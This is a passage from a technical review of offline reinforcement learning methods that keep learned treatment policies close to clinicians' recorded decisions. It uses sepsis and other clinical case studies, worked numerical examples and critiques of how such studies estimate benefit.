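Some methods train one policy to imitate doctors and raise estimated value at the same time, without a separate clone. An early clinical example is *Supervised Reinforcement Learning with Recurrent Neural Network for Dynamic Treatment Recommendation* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2018), which used 22,865 hospital admissions from MIMIC-III, covering many diseases, and divided each into days. For each day, a recurrent network recommended a set of medications, chosen from either 1,000 drugs or 180 broader categories. A second network estimated the value of the recommendations, with a reward of +15 for survival and −15 for death.

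The first network maximised

$$(1-\epsilon)\,J_{\text{value}} - \epsilon\,J_{\text{imitation}}$$

where $J_{\text{value}}$ is the estimated value of its recommendations and $J_{\text{imitation}}$ is the cross-entropy between them and the doctors' prescriptions, drug by drug. Since cross-entropy equals the KL divergence from the doctors' distribution plus a constant, this is a penalty of the reversed kind. Dividing the objective by $1-\epsilon$ shows that $\epsilon/(1-\epsilon)$ does the job of $\beta$.

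To measure agreement with doctors, Wang and colleagues divided the number of drugs on both lists by the number on either. If a doctor prescribed three drugs and the policy kept two of them and replaced the third, the overlap would be 2/4, or 0.5. These are the results for drug categories:

| Method | Overlap with doctors | Estimated mortality |
|---|---|---|
| Deep Q-learning without imitation | 0.109 | 20.3% |
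| Deep Q-learning with imitation added | 0.206 | 19.8% |
| Recurrent network, imitation only | 0.512 | 21.7% |
| Combined objective | 0.563 | 15.3% |

With an overlap of 0.109, Q-learning alone recommended almost entirely different drugs from the doctors. Adding the imitation term to the same Q-learning method nearly doubled the overlap, and the full method raised it much further, though its architecture was also different. Both overlap and estimated mortality were best when $\epsilon$ was 0.5 to 0.6. Because one term is in units of reward and the other in nats, doubling every reward would change the best $\epsilon$, so a value near 0.5 does not mean that imitation and outcomes counted about equally.

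The overlap figures are direct measurements, but the mortality figures are much weaker evidence. Wang and colleagues sorted the learned values of the doctors' treatments into narrow ranges and calculated what share of the values in each range belonged to patients who died, which gave a curve relating value to mortality. They then averaged each policy's learned values and read its estimated mortality off the curve. The calculation uses no outcomes from patients treated under the new prescriptions, so if the second network overrates a policy, that policy's estimated mortality will be too low.

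The method would be unreliable even if the values were accurate. Among the recorded treatments, a high value mostly identifies a patient who was already less ill, and such patients seldom die. The curve therefore reflects differences between patients. Using it to estimate a new policy's mortality assumes that when a change of drugs raises a sick patient's predicted value, that patient becomes as likely to survive as a healthier one. Wang and colleagues themselves caution that the estimate is not the mortality in a real clinical setting.

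Observed mortality was lowest, at 1.6 percent, where the doctors' prescriptions differed least from the policy's. As with the AI Clinician, this pattern is not evidence that following the policy helps patients, because sicker patients probably receive more drugs, which leaves more room for the prescriptions to differ.

### Lowering the values of unusual treatments

A learner can also stay close to clinicians' recorded decisions without fitting a clone, by lowering the estimated values of treatments that the records do not support. *Know Your Boundaries* (2022) proves that subtracting a penalty from the values is equivalent to penalizing KL divergence from a reference policy, and that the subtracted penalty determines this policy.

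The best-known method of this kind comes from Kumar, Zhou and colleagues (2020), in *Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning*. Conservative Q-learning fits $Q(s,a)$ to the usual Q-learning target, written $y(s,a)$ here, but adds a term that lowers the values of actions the current policy favours and raises the values of actions in the records:

$$\alpha\Bigl(\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi}[Q(s,a)] - \mathbb{E}_{a\sim\text{records}}[Q(s,a)]\Bigr) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{records}}\bigl[(Q(s,a)-y(s,a))^2\bigr]$$

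If the learner can set the value of each action separately, the minimum is at

$$Q(s,a) = y(s,a) - \alpha\left(\frac{\pi(a \mid s)}{\mu(a \mid s)} - 1\right)$$

where $\mu$ is the share of clinicians' decisions. The clinicians' policy appears in the result even though nobody has modelled it, because the recorded actions arrive in those proportions.

The four-dose policy with $\beta = 0.1$ gives the high dose about 24 times as often as clinicians do. With the cloned probabilities as $\mu$ and $\alpha = 0.01$, this overuse lowers the dose's value from 0.95 to 0.72. The value of no vasopressor, which the policy underuses, rises from 0.50 to 0.51. The learner would then shift its policy away from the high dose, and the next correction would be smaller.

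Averaged over the policy's choices, the reduction is $\alpha$ times

$$\sum_a \frac{(\pi(a)-\mu(a))^2}{\mu(a)}$$

which is the Pearson $\chi^2$ divergence, as *Reducing Conservativeness Oriented Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2021) notes. It grows faster than KL divergence when a policy adopts rare treatments. Between the policies for $\beta = 0.5$ and $\beta = 0.1$, KL divergence increases about 70-fold, and the $\chi^2$ divergence increases from 0.045 to 10.7, or more than 200-fold.

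Kumar and colleagues prove that with a large enough $\alpha$ the policy's estimated value is a lower bound on its true value. *Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2020), a review of the field, says that a version which only lowers values, without the term that raises them for recorded actions, tends to be too pessimistic. In Kumar and colleagues' experiments, conservative Q-learning was the only method to beat simple cloning on several sets of records from human operators. However, its performance depends on the quality of the records. In *Reducing Conservativeness Oriented Offline Reinforcement Learning*, which tested mixtures of expert and random records for two simulated robots, performance fell as the random share grew.

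### Learning only from recorded treatments

Kostrikov, Nair and Levine (2021), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Q-Learning*, avoid asking for the value of an unrecorded action at all. Implicit Q-learning replaces the maximum in the Q-learning target with an *expectile*, a kind of average that leans towards the high values among recorded actions. The learner chooses $V(s)$ to minimise

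$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{records}}\Bigl[\,\bigl|\tau - \mathbf{1}(u<0)\bigr|\,u^2\Bigr], \qquad u = Q(s,a)-V(s)$$

The indicator $\mathbf{1}(u<0)$ is 1 when the action is worth less than $V(s)$ and 0 otherwise. With $\tau = 0.5$, actions worth more and less than $V(s)$ count equally, and $V(s)$ is the mean of the actions' values. With $\tau = 0.9$, actions better than $V(s)$ count nine times as much as worse ones. As $\tau$ approaches 1, $V(s)$ approaches the highest value among recorded actions.

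With the recorded shares from the four-dose example (0.50, 0.30, 0.18 and 0.02), the mean value is 0.575. The expectile is 0.67 at $\tau = 0.9$ and 0.82 at $\tau = 0.99$. The inflated 0.95 has limited influence at moderate settings because few patients received the high dose. But implicit Q-learning does not correct that value, because it excludes only actions missing from the records, and the records include two lucky patients who received the high dose.

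After fitting the values, Kostrikov and colleagues train a policy to copy the recorded actions, giving each example the weight $e^{(Q(s,a)-V(s))/\beta}$. A flexible enough network would then learn probabilities proportional to

$$\mu(a \mid s)\,e^{Q(s,a)/\beta}$$

This is again the solution of the KL-penalised problem, but with the clinicians' actual frequencies in place of the clone's. Kostrikov and colleagues use the inverse of the setting, $1/\beta$, and note that the method behaves like cloning when this inverse is small.

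### Did implicit Q-learning collapse to cloning?

*From Robotics to Sepsis Treatment* reports that implicit Q-learning did this on sepsis records from MIMIC-III. The paper proposes a variant, Geo-IQL, which reduces the reward for a recorded treatment if the ten most similar pairs of state and treatment are far away. The 30 percent of records closest to their neighbors receive no penalty.

| Measure | Implicit Q-learning | Geo-IQL |
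|---|---|---|
| Agreement with clinicians' choices | 68.7% | 64.2% |
| Average probability given to clinicians' choices | 0.574 | 0.568 |
| KL divergence from clinicians | 0.0057 | 0.0052 |
| Gain in learned value over clinicians' choices | −0.0169 | +0.0138 |

The paper interprets the higher agreement and the negative gain as signs that implicit Q-learning merely imitates clinicians, and the positive gain as active improvement. But the sepsis results include no cloned policy for comparison. On the three simulated robots in the same paper, implicit Q-learning clearly beat cloning, for example by 80.1 to 51.9 on the one-legged hopper. The paper also doesn't give the value of $\beta$ for the sepsis run, so a heavy penalty could explain the result as well as a fault in the method. By KL divergence, the policy with the positive gain is slightly closer to the clinicians than the implicit Q-learning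 policy is, which conflicts with the paper's interpretation.

The gain of 0.0138 does not show improvement either. It is the learned value of the policy's choices minus the learned value of the clinicians' choices, and each method's gain is calculated from the values it learned. Geo-IQL learned its values from altered rewards, so the two gains are not on the same scale. A policy trained to prefer treatments with high learned values should score well on those values whether or not they are right. In the four-dose example with $\beta = 0.1$, the same calculation gives a gain of 0.21 for a policy that makes patients worse off. The policy's closeness to the clinicians does not make the gain more credible, since *BRAC+* (2021) proves that the difference in learned values can be arbitrarily large even when the KL divergence is small.

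The negative gain for implicit Q-learning is also odd. A perfect clone that sampled doses from the clinicians' probabilities would have an average gain of zero, and the formula above should do no worse. The negative gain may come from imperfect fitting or from scoring only the policy's most likely dose.

*Confounding Masquerading as Improvement* (Rhee, 2026) measured how misleading a learner's own values can be. Rhee used a Korean stroke registry to train learners to choose patients' antithrombotic drugs, such as antiplatelets and anticoagulants. Over about 450 training runs, the learners' own estimates were 5 to 131 times as large as those from *fitted Q-evaluation*, which trains a separate value function for the finished policy. Rhee advises against interpreting a learner's own estimate alone if it is at least twice the separate one. The sepsis test reports no separate estimate. Pei and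 colleagues' system also uses expectiles to score doses, but they treat those scores as approximations and assess the final policy with fitted Q-evaluation and a doubly robust method.

### Choosing the weight

Every method above has a setting that controls how far the policy may depart from clinicians' decisions: $\beta$, $\epsilon$, or $\alpha$ in conservative Q-learning. Wu and colleagues concluded that proper settings may matter more than the choice among such methods. They tried five weights and six learning rates for each method and picked the best settings by running the policies in the simulator. They also checked whether the learned values could be used to identify the best settings, and found them unreliable for this.

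The four-dose example shows why. The last column again assumes that the high dose's true value is 0.40.

| $\beta$ | Probability of high dose | KL from clone | Estimated value | True value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No departure | 0.02 | 0 | 0.555 | 0.544 |
| 1 | 0.03 | 0.004 | 0.563 | 0.547 |
| 0.5 | 0.04 | 0.02 | 0.573 | 0.549 |
| 0.3 | 0.07 | 0.06 | 0.590 | 0.551 |
| 0.2 | 0.13 | 0.19 | 0.619 | 0.549 |
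| 0.1 | 0.47 | 1.3 | 0.765 | 0.505 |
| 0.05 | 0.96 | 3.6 | 0.937 | 0.411 |

As the penalty gets lighter, the estimated value keeps rising, but the true value peaks near $\beta = 0.3$ and then falls well below the clone's. Researchers working with real records cannot observe the true value.

They can instead agree on a tolerated divergence before training, together with the clinicians who would use the policy. The limit might be 0.1 nats on average, with a separate limit for the sickest patients. They then train policies with a range of penalty weights, each perhaps a third of the one before, and discard any policy that exceeds either limit on held-out patients. In the example, a limit of 0.1 nats rules out every $\beta$ smaller than 0.3 in the table.

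Next they compare the remaining policies using outcomes from patients not used in training. The comparison is more reliable when the penalty is heavy. In the example's 100 records, the two high-dose patients would carry about 4 percent of the total importance weight at $\beta = 0.5$ and 40 percent at $\beta = 0.1$. At the lower value, the estimate would depend largely on whether those two survived. Fitted Q-evaluation avoids such weights, but it has to extrapolate when treatments are rare. The highest of several noisy estimates tends to be too high, so the chosen policy needs a final estimate from a third group of patients.

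Rhee's sweep shows that such a comparison may reveal little. The figures are fitted Q-evaluation estimates of the difference in value from the physicians' policy, on a scale where one point on the seven-level disability score equals 0.167.

| Weight $\alpha$ in conservative Q-learning | Difference from physicians | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | +0.0025 | −0.0071 to +0.0122 |
| 1 | −0.0088 | −0.0215 to +0.0040 |
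| 2 | −0.0012 | −0.0104 to +0.0080 |
| 4 | +0.0021 | −0.0081 to +0.0123 |
| 8 | −0.0038 | −0.0146 to +0.0070 |

Every interval includes zero, and the estimates show no trend as the weight grows, so choosing 0.5 for its slightly higher estimate would mean relying on noise. In the same screen, implicit Q-learning did worse than the physicians by 0.0117, with an interval that excludes zero. When the candidates are this hard to tell apart, the heaviest penalty is the sensible choice, since nothing in the records justifies departing further from practice.

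Policies can also be compared by having them treat simulated patients. *MedGym* (Wang, Kawano and colleagues, 2026) does this for sepsis, using a simulator built from MIMIC-III to score policies, including ones from conservative Q-learning. This exposes policies that do well only on their own learned values, but the simulator contains no more information about rare doses than the records it was built from.

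### Letting training set the weight

Training can also adjust the weight automatically, raising it when the policy is too far from the reference and lowering it when the policy is closer than it needs to be. *Catastrophic Goodhart* describes this as common practice with language models, where the weight is adjusted to reach a chosen KL divergence.

Han, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Automatic Constraint Policy Optimization based on Continuous Constraint Interpolation Framework*, let the type of limit vary as well as its strength. Their best policy has the form

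$$\pi(a) \propto \hat\mu(a)^{\lambda/\beta}\,e^{Q(a)/\beta}$$

When $\lambda = \beta$, this is the KL-penalised solution. When $\lambda = 0$, the clone's probabilities no longer matter, except that doses to which it gives zero probability remain excluded. In the four-dose example with $\beta = 0.5$, the high dose then gets 40 percent instead of 4. When $\lambda$ is twice $\beta$, the high dose gets 0.2 percent and no vasopressor gets 75 percent, up from 60 percent under the clone. A very large $\lambda$ therefore produces a policy that always gives the most common treatment instead of varying treatment as clinicians do.

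Training adjusts $\lambda$ to keep the average of $\ln\hat\mu(a \mid s)$, over the doses the policy chooses, above a threshold. In the example, a threshold of −1.1 would bring $\lambda$ close to $\beta$. Han and colleagues report gains on two sets of non-clinical benchmark tasks. Someone still has to choose the threshold, but it is somewhat easier to discuss than the weight $\lambda$, which is hard to interpret.

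*Online Optimization for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025) applies a similar weight to a limit on costs rather than to distance from clinicians' decisions. According to the paper, choosing a fixed weight would normally require trying policies out, so its training method samples from a list of candidate weights and learns which to favour.

Adjusting the penalty's weight automatically isn't always better than fixing it. When Wu and colleagues tested an earlier method with its recommended threshold, the weight kept rising throughout training because the policy almost never stayed within the threshold. A fixed weight did slightly better, although they had used the simulator to help choose it.

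## Limiting which actions the policy may choose

A penalty discourages some doses but leaves all of them available. A second family of methods rules out some doses, then picks the remaining dose with the highest estimated value. In the four-dose example, the clone assigns a probability of 0.60 to no vasopressor, 0.30 to the low dose, 0.08 to the medium dose and 0.02 to the high dose. Their estimated values are 0.50, 0.60, 0.70 and 0.95. Without a restriction, the learner gives every patient the high dose, whose true value is only 0.40.

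### A probability threshold

The simplest rule drops treatments that clinicians seldom chose. Peng and colleagues looked at the 300 past patients most similar to the current one, assigned zero probability to any treatment that fewer than 1 percent of them received, and rescaled the remaining probabilities. The researchers considered such rare treatments likely to be dangerous.

One percent of 300 is only three patients, and in the four-dose example this threshold would keep the high dose. Peng and colleagues' learning target also took its maximum over all 25 treatments, so a rare treatment's inflated value could spread to earlier states before the threshold removed the treatment.

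Batch-constrained Q-learning applies the threshold during learning too. Fujimoto, Conti and colleagues (2019), in *Benchmarking Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, gave a version for a fixed list of actions. A treatment stays in play if its probability exceeds a fraction $\tau$ of the commonest treatment's probability:

$$\pi(s) = \underset{a\,:\,\hat\mu(a \mid s)\, >\, \tau \max_{a'} \hat\mu(a' \mid s)}{\arg\max}\ Q(s,a)$$

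The Q-learning target also takes its maximum over the shortened list, so it never uses the values of excluded treatments. With $\tau = 0$ this is ordinary Q-learning, and as $\tau$ approaches 1 the policy copies the most common treatment. Fujimoto and colleagues used 0.3. In the example, that makes the cut-off 0.3 × 0.60, or 0.18, so the policy can choose only between no vasopressor and the low dose. The low dose has the higher value, so every patient gets it.

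This choice depends on the clone's calibration. If the clone had matched the records, the medium dose would have had a probability of 0.18 and the cut-off would have been 0.15. The medium dose would have passed the cut-off, and every patient would have received it instead.

A relative threshold is strict where clinicians agree. Once the clone gives one treatment a probability above 0.77, no other treatment can pass a threshold of 0.3, and the policy must choose that treatment. Because clinicians often continue the previous dose, this can prevent the policy from changing a treatment once it has started. If the policy starts a low dose and the clone then gives continuing it a probability of 0.80, the policy must continue, even if stopping has a higher estimated value. A penalty would discourage stopping but still allow it.

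Fujimoto and colleagues tested batch-constrained Q-learning on nine Atari games, using 10 million recorded moves per game from a partly trained program that, in most episodes, moved at random a fifth of the time. The method beat every other offline method in all nine games. In most of them, though, it only matched the same program without the random moves, and they describe the result as closer to robust imitation than to real improvement. The threshold removes rare actions, which is useful when they are random moves in a game, but a rare dose in a hospital may be a doctor's response to something missing from the record.

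### Deferring to clinicians on diuretics

Lee and colleagues' study of loop diuretics combined a batch constraint with a method that steers the policy away from states and treatments with uncertain results. Each day, the policy either gives the drug or withholds it. With only two options, a relative threshold of 0.3 would exclude an option only if clinicians chose it less than 23 percent of the time.

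Lee and colleagues then added their own restriction, which makes the policy follow the clinicians in the 36 of 60 patient states where neither option seemed to change the outcome much. In 22 of the other states, the policy recommends what most clinicians did. It goes against the majority in the remaining two, where it always recommends the diuretic and clinicians gave it 34 and 35 percent of the time. Patients in these two states were older than average and had signs of mild kidney impairment, which Lee and colleagues think could explain the doctors' hesitancy.

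On the 2019 test admissions, estimated mortality was 5.7 percent under the policy and 6.2 percent under clinicians (95 percent interval for the difference, −0.03 to 1.05 percentage points). Among the 2,152 admissions that passed through either of the two disputed states, it was 2.2 percent under the policy and 3.8 percent under clinicians (interval for the difference, 0.4 to 2.8 points). That is about 34 fewer deaths, compared with about 35 fewer across all 6,805 admissions. Nearly all of the estimated gain therefore comes from these two states, and it could disappear if doctors had unrecorded reasons for withholding the drug there.

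The batch constraint was not enough by itself. When Lee and colleagues removed the deference to clinicians, no policy reached an effective sample size of 10 percent of the validation patients. A policy that always makes the majority choice still differs from doctors who sometimes choose otherwise, and the differences accumulate over a stay. If it matches 80 percent of decisions each day, it matches every decision in only 17 percent of eight-day stays. With the deference, the effective sample size on the test admissions was 3,168.

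### Keeping clinicians' probabilities where data are scarce

Baseline bootstrapping also falls back on clinicians, but it does so treatment by treatment, according to how many records there are. Laroche, Trichelair and Tachet des Combes (2017), in *Safe Policy Improvement with Baseline Bootstrapping*, set out the rule:

1. Count how often each treatment appears in each state.
2. If a treatment appears fewer than $m$ times, keep its probability under the clinicians' policy.
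3. Give all the remaining probability to the best-valued treatment among those with enough records.

In the example's 100 records, the four doses appear 50, 30, 18 and 2 times. With $m = 20$ and the clone as the baseline, the medium and high doses keep their probabilities of 0.08 and 0.02, and the low dose gets the remaining 0.90. With $m = 10$, the medium dose also has enough records, and it gets 0.98. With $m = 40$, only "no vasopressor" has enough records, and it keeps its 0.60.

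A minimum count and a relative threshold can lead to opposite decisions. With 10,000 records of this state, the high dose would appear about 200 times, enough for a useful estimate of its effect. A minimum count of 100 would allow it, but a relative threshold of 0.3 would still exclude it. In a state with five records, a treatment given twice would pass the relative threshold but fall below any sensible minimum count.

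The rule comes with a guarantee for problems with a finite number of states. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the new policy's true value is no more than $\zeta$ below the clinicians', where

$$\zeta = \frac{4V_{\max}}{1-\gamma}\sqrt{\frac{2}{m}\ln\frac{2|S||A|\,2^{|S|}}{\delta}} \;-\; \text{estimated improvement}$$

Here $|S|$ and $|A|$ are the numbers of states and treatments, and $V_{\max}$ is the largest possible return. A larger $m$ shrinks the first term but leaves less room for improvement.

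The guarantee has no practical value for a sepsis policy. With the AI Clinician's 750 states and 25 treatments, $\gamma = 0.99$, 95 percent confidence, and returns between −1 and 1, $m$ would have to be about 17 billion to bring the first term down to 0.1. Researchers use far smaller minimums in experiments, such as the 10 in *Safe Policy Improvement with Soft Baseline Bootstrapping* (2019), so the case for the method rests on how well it performs in tests.

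A variant lets the policy lower the probability of a rarely given treatment but not raise it. According to *Safe Policy Improvement Approaches and their Limitations* (2022), this variant has no guarantee, but it did better than the original in its inventors' benchmarks. If both of the example's high-dose patients had died, the variant would stop giving the high dose, while the original would keep its probability at 0.02.

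The 2019 soft version replaces the cut-off with a budget:

$$\sum_a e(s,a)\,\bigl|\pi(a \mid s)-\mu(a \mid s)\bigr| \le \epsilon$$

The weight $e(s,a)$ is larger for treatments with fewer records. If it is one over the square root of the number of records and $\epsilon = 0.1$, the policy can move 31 percentage points of probability from no vasopressor to the low dose, but only 12 to the high dose.

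All of this assumes that someone knows the clinicians' policy. Simão, Laroche and Tachet des Combes (2019), in *Safe Policy Improvement with an Estimated Baseline Policy*, proved that if researchers estimate it from counts instead, the permitted shortfall grows by

$$\frac{2R_{\max}}{1-\gamma}\sqrt{\frac{3|S||A|+4\ln(1/\delta')}{2n}}$$

where $R_{\max}$ is the largest reward, $n$ is the number of patients and $\delta'$ allows for the chance that the estimate is unusually bad. No choice of $m$ reduces this term. Simão and colleagues explain why it has to be there. Without it, someone could take an empty set of records, pretend that an ideal policy had produced it, and obtain a guarantee of near-ideal results. The term also depends on patients rather than windows, so a few very long stays do little to reduce it.

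An experiment on a simulated helicopter measured how much performance is lost when the policy has to be estimated, using 1,000 sets of records for each method. The percentages show how often the new policy beat the one that produced the records.

| Policy | Average score, 3,000 moves | Beat original | Average score, 10,000 moves | Beat original |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original policy | 2.27 | | 2.27 | |
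| Neural-network clone | 1.47 | 0.2% | 1.88 | 3.2% |
| Bootstrapping, original policy known | 2.85 | 92.8% | 3.34 | 99.2% |
| Bootstrapping from the clone | 2.29 | 58.2% | 2.97 | 97.3% |
| Soft version from the clone | 2.48 | 76.0% | 3.30 | 99.6% |
| Deep Q-learning, no restriction | −0.77 | 0.1% | 0.25 | 7.6% |

The clone flew worse than the policy it imitated, and this hurt learning when there were few records. Policies bootstrapped from the clone then beat the original only 58 percent of the time, compared with 93 percent for policies bootstrapped from the original itself. Hospital researchers have to use a clone because they never have the clinicians' actual policy.

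### The commonest treatments

Matsson and colleagues keep the $k$ treatments with the highest probability under a decision-tree clone and discard the rest. In one version the policy chooses among them in the clone's proportions:

$$\pi(a \mid s) = \frac{\hat\mu(a \mid s)}{Z_k} \quad \text{for the } k \text{ commonest treatments}$$

where $Z_k$ is the sum of their probabilities. With $k = 2$ in the example, no vasopressor gets 0.67 and the low dose 0.33. The KL divergence from the clone is simply $-\ln Z_k$, here 0.11 nats. This policy makes no use of outcomes. Its rationale is that the records pool many doctors' judgement, so standardising on their usual choices may remove unwarranted variation.

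The other version takes the $k$ most common treatments in each group of the tree and picks the one with the best average outcome among that group's patients. With $k = 2$ and the example's estimated values, it gives everyone the low dose, as the threshold did. Matsson and colleagues warn that hidden differences between patients in a group could make this policy look better than it is. In their sepsis data, a larger $k$ left more patients for evaluating the first version and fewer for evaluating the second.

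A fixed $k$ keeps the same number of actions however much clinicians agree. When they make the same choice 97 percent of the time, $k = 2$ still allows the second most common choice, which has a probability of at most 0.03. But $k = 2$ also discards three of five treatments when clinicians divide evenly among them, even though those three have as much evidence as the two it keeps.

### The best of several samples

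Another way to restrict the choice is to draw $N$ doses at random from the clone and give the one with the highest estimated value. The original batch-constrained Q-learning, in *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration* (2018), similarly drew its candidates from a model of the recorded actions, because the actions were continuous and could not all be listed.

The resulting probabilities have an exact formula. Let $F(a)$ be the clone's total probability for doses valued no higher than $a$, and $F^-(a)$ its total for doses valued strictly lower. All $N$ samples fall at or below $a$ with probability $F(a)^N$, and all fall below it with probability $F^-(a)^N$. The best sample is $a$ when the first of these happens without the second:

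$$\pi_N(a) = F(a)^N - F^-(a)^N$$

For the low dose with $N = 8$, this is $0.90^8 - 0.60^8$, or 0.41. The probability is 0.02 for no vasopressor, 0.42 for the medium dose and 0.15 for the high dose. The estimated values are used only to rank the doses, so raising the high dose's value from 0.95 to 5 would leave its probability at 0.15, the chance that it appears at least once in eight draws.

The KL divergence from the clone also has a limit that doesn't depend on the values:

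$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi_N \,\|\, \hat\mu) \le \ln N - \frac{N-1}{N}$$

Researchers had commonly treated this formula as exact, but Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) proved in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that it gives only an upper bound. It overstates the divergence when the same answer can appear more than once among the samples. With two equally likely answers, for example, the divergence can never exceed $\ln 2$, or 0.69, while the formula keeps growing with $N$. The formula can be nearly exact for language models, because they seldom write the same long text twice, but it can be much too high for a policy that chooses from a short list of doses.

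| Samples $N$ | Probability of high dose | KL from clone | Upper bound | True value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.02 | 0 | 0 | 0.544 |
| 4 | 0.08 | 0.52 | 0.64 | 0.598 |
| 8 | 0.15 | 1.07 | 1.20 | 0.610 |
| 32 | 0.48 | 2.32 | 2.50 | 0.554 |
| 100 | 0.87 | 3.34 | 3.62 | 0.440 |

With a hundred samples, the policy is close to unrestricted maximisation, and patients do worse than under the clone. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (2025) analyses this failure for language models whose learned reward differs from the true one, and proposes a selection rule that limits the $\chi^2$ divergence instead. Selection can also fail because there are too few good candidates, and *Best-of-Tails* (2026) explains that it works only if the reference already gives good answers a reasonable probability. If the clone gave the right dose a probability of 0.01, choosing the best of eight samples would give that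 dose to at most 8 percent of patients.

A bound of 1.20 nats still allows a large clinical change. In the example, choosing the best of eight samples cuts the share of patients without a vasopressor from 60 percent to 2 percent. The bound also applies to only one order of the two policies in the divergence. For the reversed divergence, *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (2024) gives a limit of $N - 1 - \ln N$, which is 4.9 nats for eight samples.

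### A language model proposes and a value model selects

Pei and colleagues built their sepsis system, R-LLMC, on this rule. Its language model, trained on clinicians' decisions, proposes eight dose combinations, and a separately trained value model selects one. Another model writes an explanation after the dose is selected.

The value model consists of three networks, each with two outputs that estimate the value of every treatment. The system averages each output over the three networks and uses the smaller average as the treatment's value. A large gap between the two averages suggests that the value is an extrapolation, so the system considers sampled treatments with a large gap only if none has a small one. A gap counts as small if it is no larger than the 75th percentile of gaps among recorded treatments in the validation data. The filter and the values together still rank the treatments,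 so the exact formula and the KL bound both hold.

The table shows estimated values for 500 MIMIC-III test patients, with survival counted as +1 and death as −1, slightly discounted for time.

| Policy | Doubly robust | Fitted Q-evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| Clinicians, as estimated by a numerical clone | 0.667 | 0.567 |
| Language model without clinical training | 0.181 | 0.308 |
| Language model trained on clinicians' decisions | −0.108 | 0.583 |
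| Best of 8, no filter | 1.022 | 0.678 |
| Best of 8 with filter (R-LLMC) | 0.881 | 0.685 |
| Best of 4 with filter | 0.977 | 0.687 |
| Numerical clone, best of 8, no filter | 0.887 | 0.769 |
| Numerical clone, best of 8 with filter | 0.880 | 0.711 |
| Highest value among all 25 treatments | 0.931 | 0.684 |

R-LLMC's doubly robust gain over clinicians is 0.214, with a 95 percent interval of 0.091 to 0.300. By fitted Q-evaluation, training on clinicians' decisions brought the language model up to their level, and selecting among its sampled treatments by value added about 0.10. Increasing the number of samples from four to eight added nothing, because the trained model effectively chose among roughly seven treatments per state and a few samples already covered most of them. A larger language model, with 14 billion parameters instead of four billion, did much better before clinical training,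 but its final gain was about the same (0.226). The numerical clone did at least as well as either language model by fitted Q-evaluation, so the gain comes from the selection rather than the language model.

The size of the doubly robust gain is hard to believe. The test patients averaged fewer than ten decisions each, so if all of them had survived, their average return would have been about 0.92. A value of 0.881 would mean mortality fell from 15 percent to about 2 percent. Three of the estimates in the table are above 0.92, and one is above 1, which no patient's return can exceed.

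Pei and colleagues' diagnostics show why. The importance weights for R-LLMC had an effective sample size of 1.9 patients out of 500, and one patient carried two-thirds of the total weight. At each step, Pei and colleagues limited the ratio of the new policy's action probability to the clinicians' to between 1/20 and 20, and 47 percent of the ratios hit one of those limits. Many probably hit the lower one. In the four-dose example, the best of eight chooses no vasopressor about 0.03 times as often as the clone does, so the ratio for that decision, the most common in the records, would fall below 1/20. The bootstrap interval also leaves out any error in the fitted models because it holds them fixed. Fitted Q-evaluation suggests a smaller gain, 0.118, but it is not an independent check because the doubly robust method uses the same fitted values.

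Drawing candidates from the clone didn't clearly raise the estimated value either. A policy that always chose the highest-valued of all 25 treatments scored 0.684 by fitted Q-evaluation, almost the same as R-LLMC. The restriction did keep the policy closer to the records, since 92 percent of the ratios hit a limit without it.

Pei and colleagues warn that the KL bound, 1.20 nats for eight samples, applies to the distance from the language model's proposals. It does not limit the distance from the clinicians' decisions or ensure that the records contain cases of every treatment the system selects. The language model gives all 25 combinations some probability, including any that clinicians never gave to patients in the same state. If it wrongly gave one of those a probability of 0.05 and the value model ranked it first, the system would choose it for 34 percent of patients in that state and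 still stay within the bound. Even a numerical clone with no selection had an effective sample size of only 2.5, because small differences from the estimated clinician policy multiply over a stay.

They also tried the system on 571 patients at Peking University Third Hospital, where mortality was 34 percent and the system chose only vasopressor levels. They set a stricter limit there, blending each policy with a local model of the clinicians so that no treatment was more than 20 times as likely as under that model, or less than a twentieth as likely. They then moved the policies closer to the model until the weights were spread across enough patients. The gain over clinicians was 0.058, with an interval of −0.043 to 0.172. When the numerical clone made the proposals, selecting the best of eight with the filter lowered the fitted Q-evaluation estimate by 0.024. The results from this second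 hospital therefore provide no firm evidence that selection improves on clinicians' decisions.

### Limits and penalties compared

The table applies each rule to the four-dose example.

| Rule | None | Low | Medium | High | KL from clone | True value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clone | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.08 | 0.02 | 0 | 0.544 |
| No restriction | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 3.91 | 0.400 |
| Penalty, $\beta = 0.1$ | 0.16 | 0.21 | 0.16 | 0.47 | 1.3 | 0.505 |
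| Threshold of 0.3, or best of the 2 commonest | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1.20 | 0.600 |
| Bootstrapping, $m = 20$ | 0 | 0.90 | 0.08 | 0.02 | 0.99 | 0.604 |
| Best of 8 | 0.02 | 0.41 | 0.42 | 0.15 | 1.07 | 0.610 |

The penalised policy harms patients and the threshold policy helps them, although both are about equally far from the clone. Most of the penalised policy's departure from the clone is towards the high dose, which the threshold rules out. A large enough overestimate of the high dose's value can also outweigh a penalty, but it would not change any of the four restricted policies in the table.

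These limits protect only against errors about rare treatments. If the low dose were the overrated one, with a true value of 0.40, the threshold policy would still give it to every patient, and patients would do worse than with no vasopressor. A penalty with $\beta = 0.5$ would raise the low dose's share only from 30 percent to 32 percent. In Fujimoto and colleagues' tests on Atari games, one method with a KL penalty often started well and then failed when its value estimates diverged, although they thought more tuning might have kept it stable.

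A hard limit can also exclude the right treatment. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) points out that batch-constrained Q-learning cannot find the best action if the recorded policy never took it, however much data there is. A probability threshold also excludes treatments that clinicians gave only occasionally, even if the records contain enough cases to show that they work. Baseline bootstrapping would allow those treatments.

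Researchers can also combine the two approaches by removing rarely used doses and then applying a penalty to the rest. With a threshold of 0.3 and $\beta = 0.05$, the example policy gives the low dose to 79 percent of patients and no vasopressor to 21 percent. Its true value is 0.579, compared with 0.411 for the same penalty without the threshold.

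## Measuring how far the policy has moved and what it is worth

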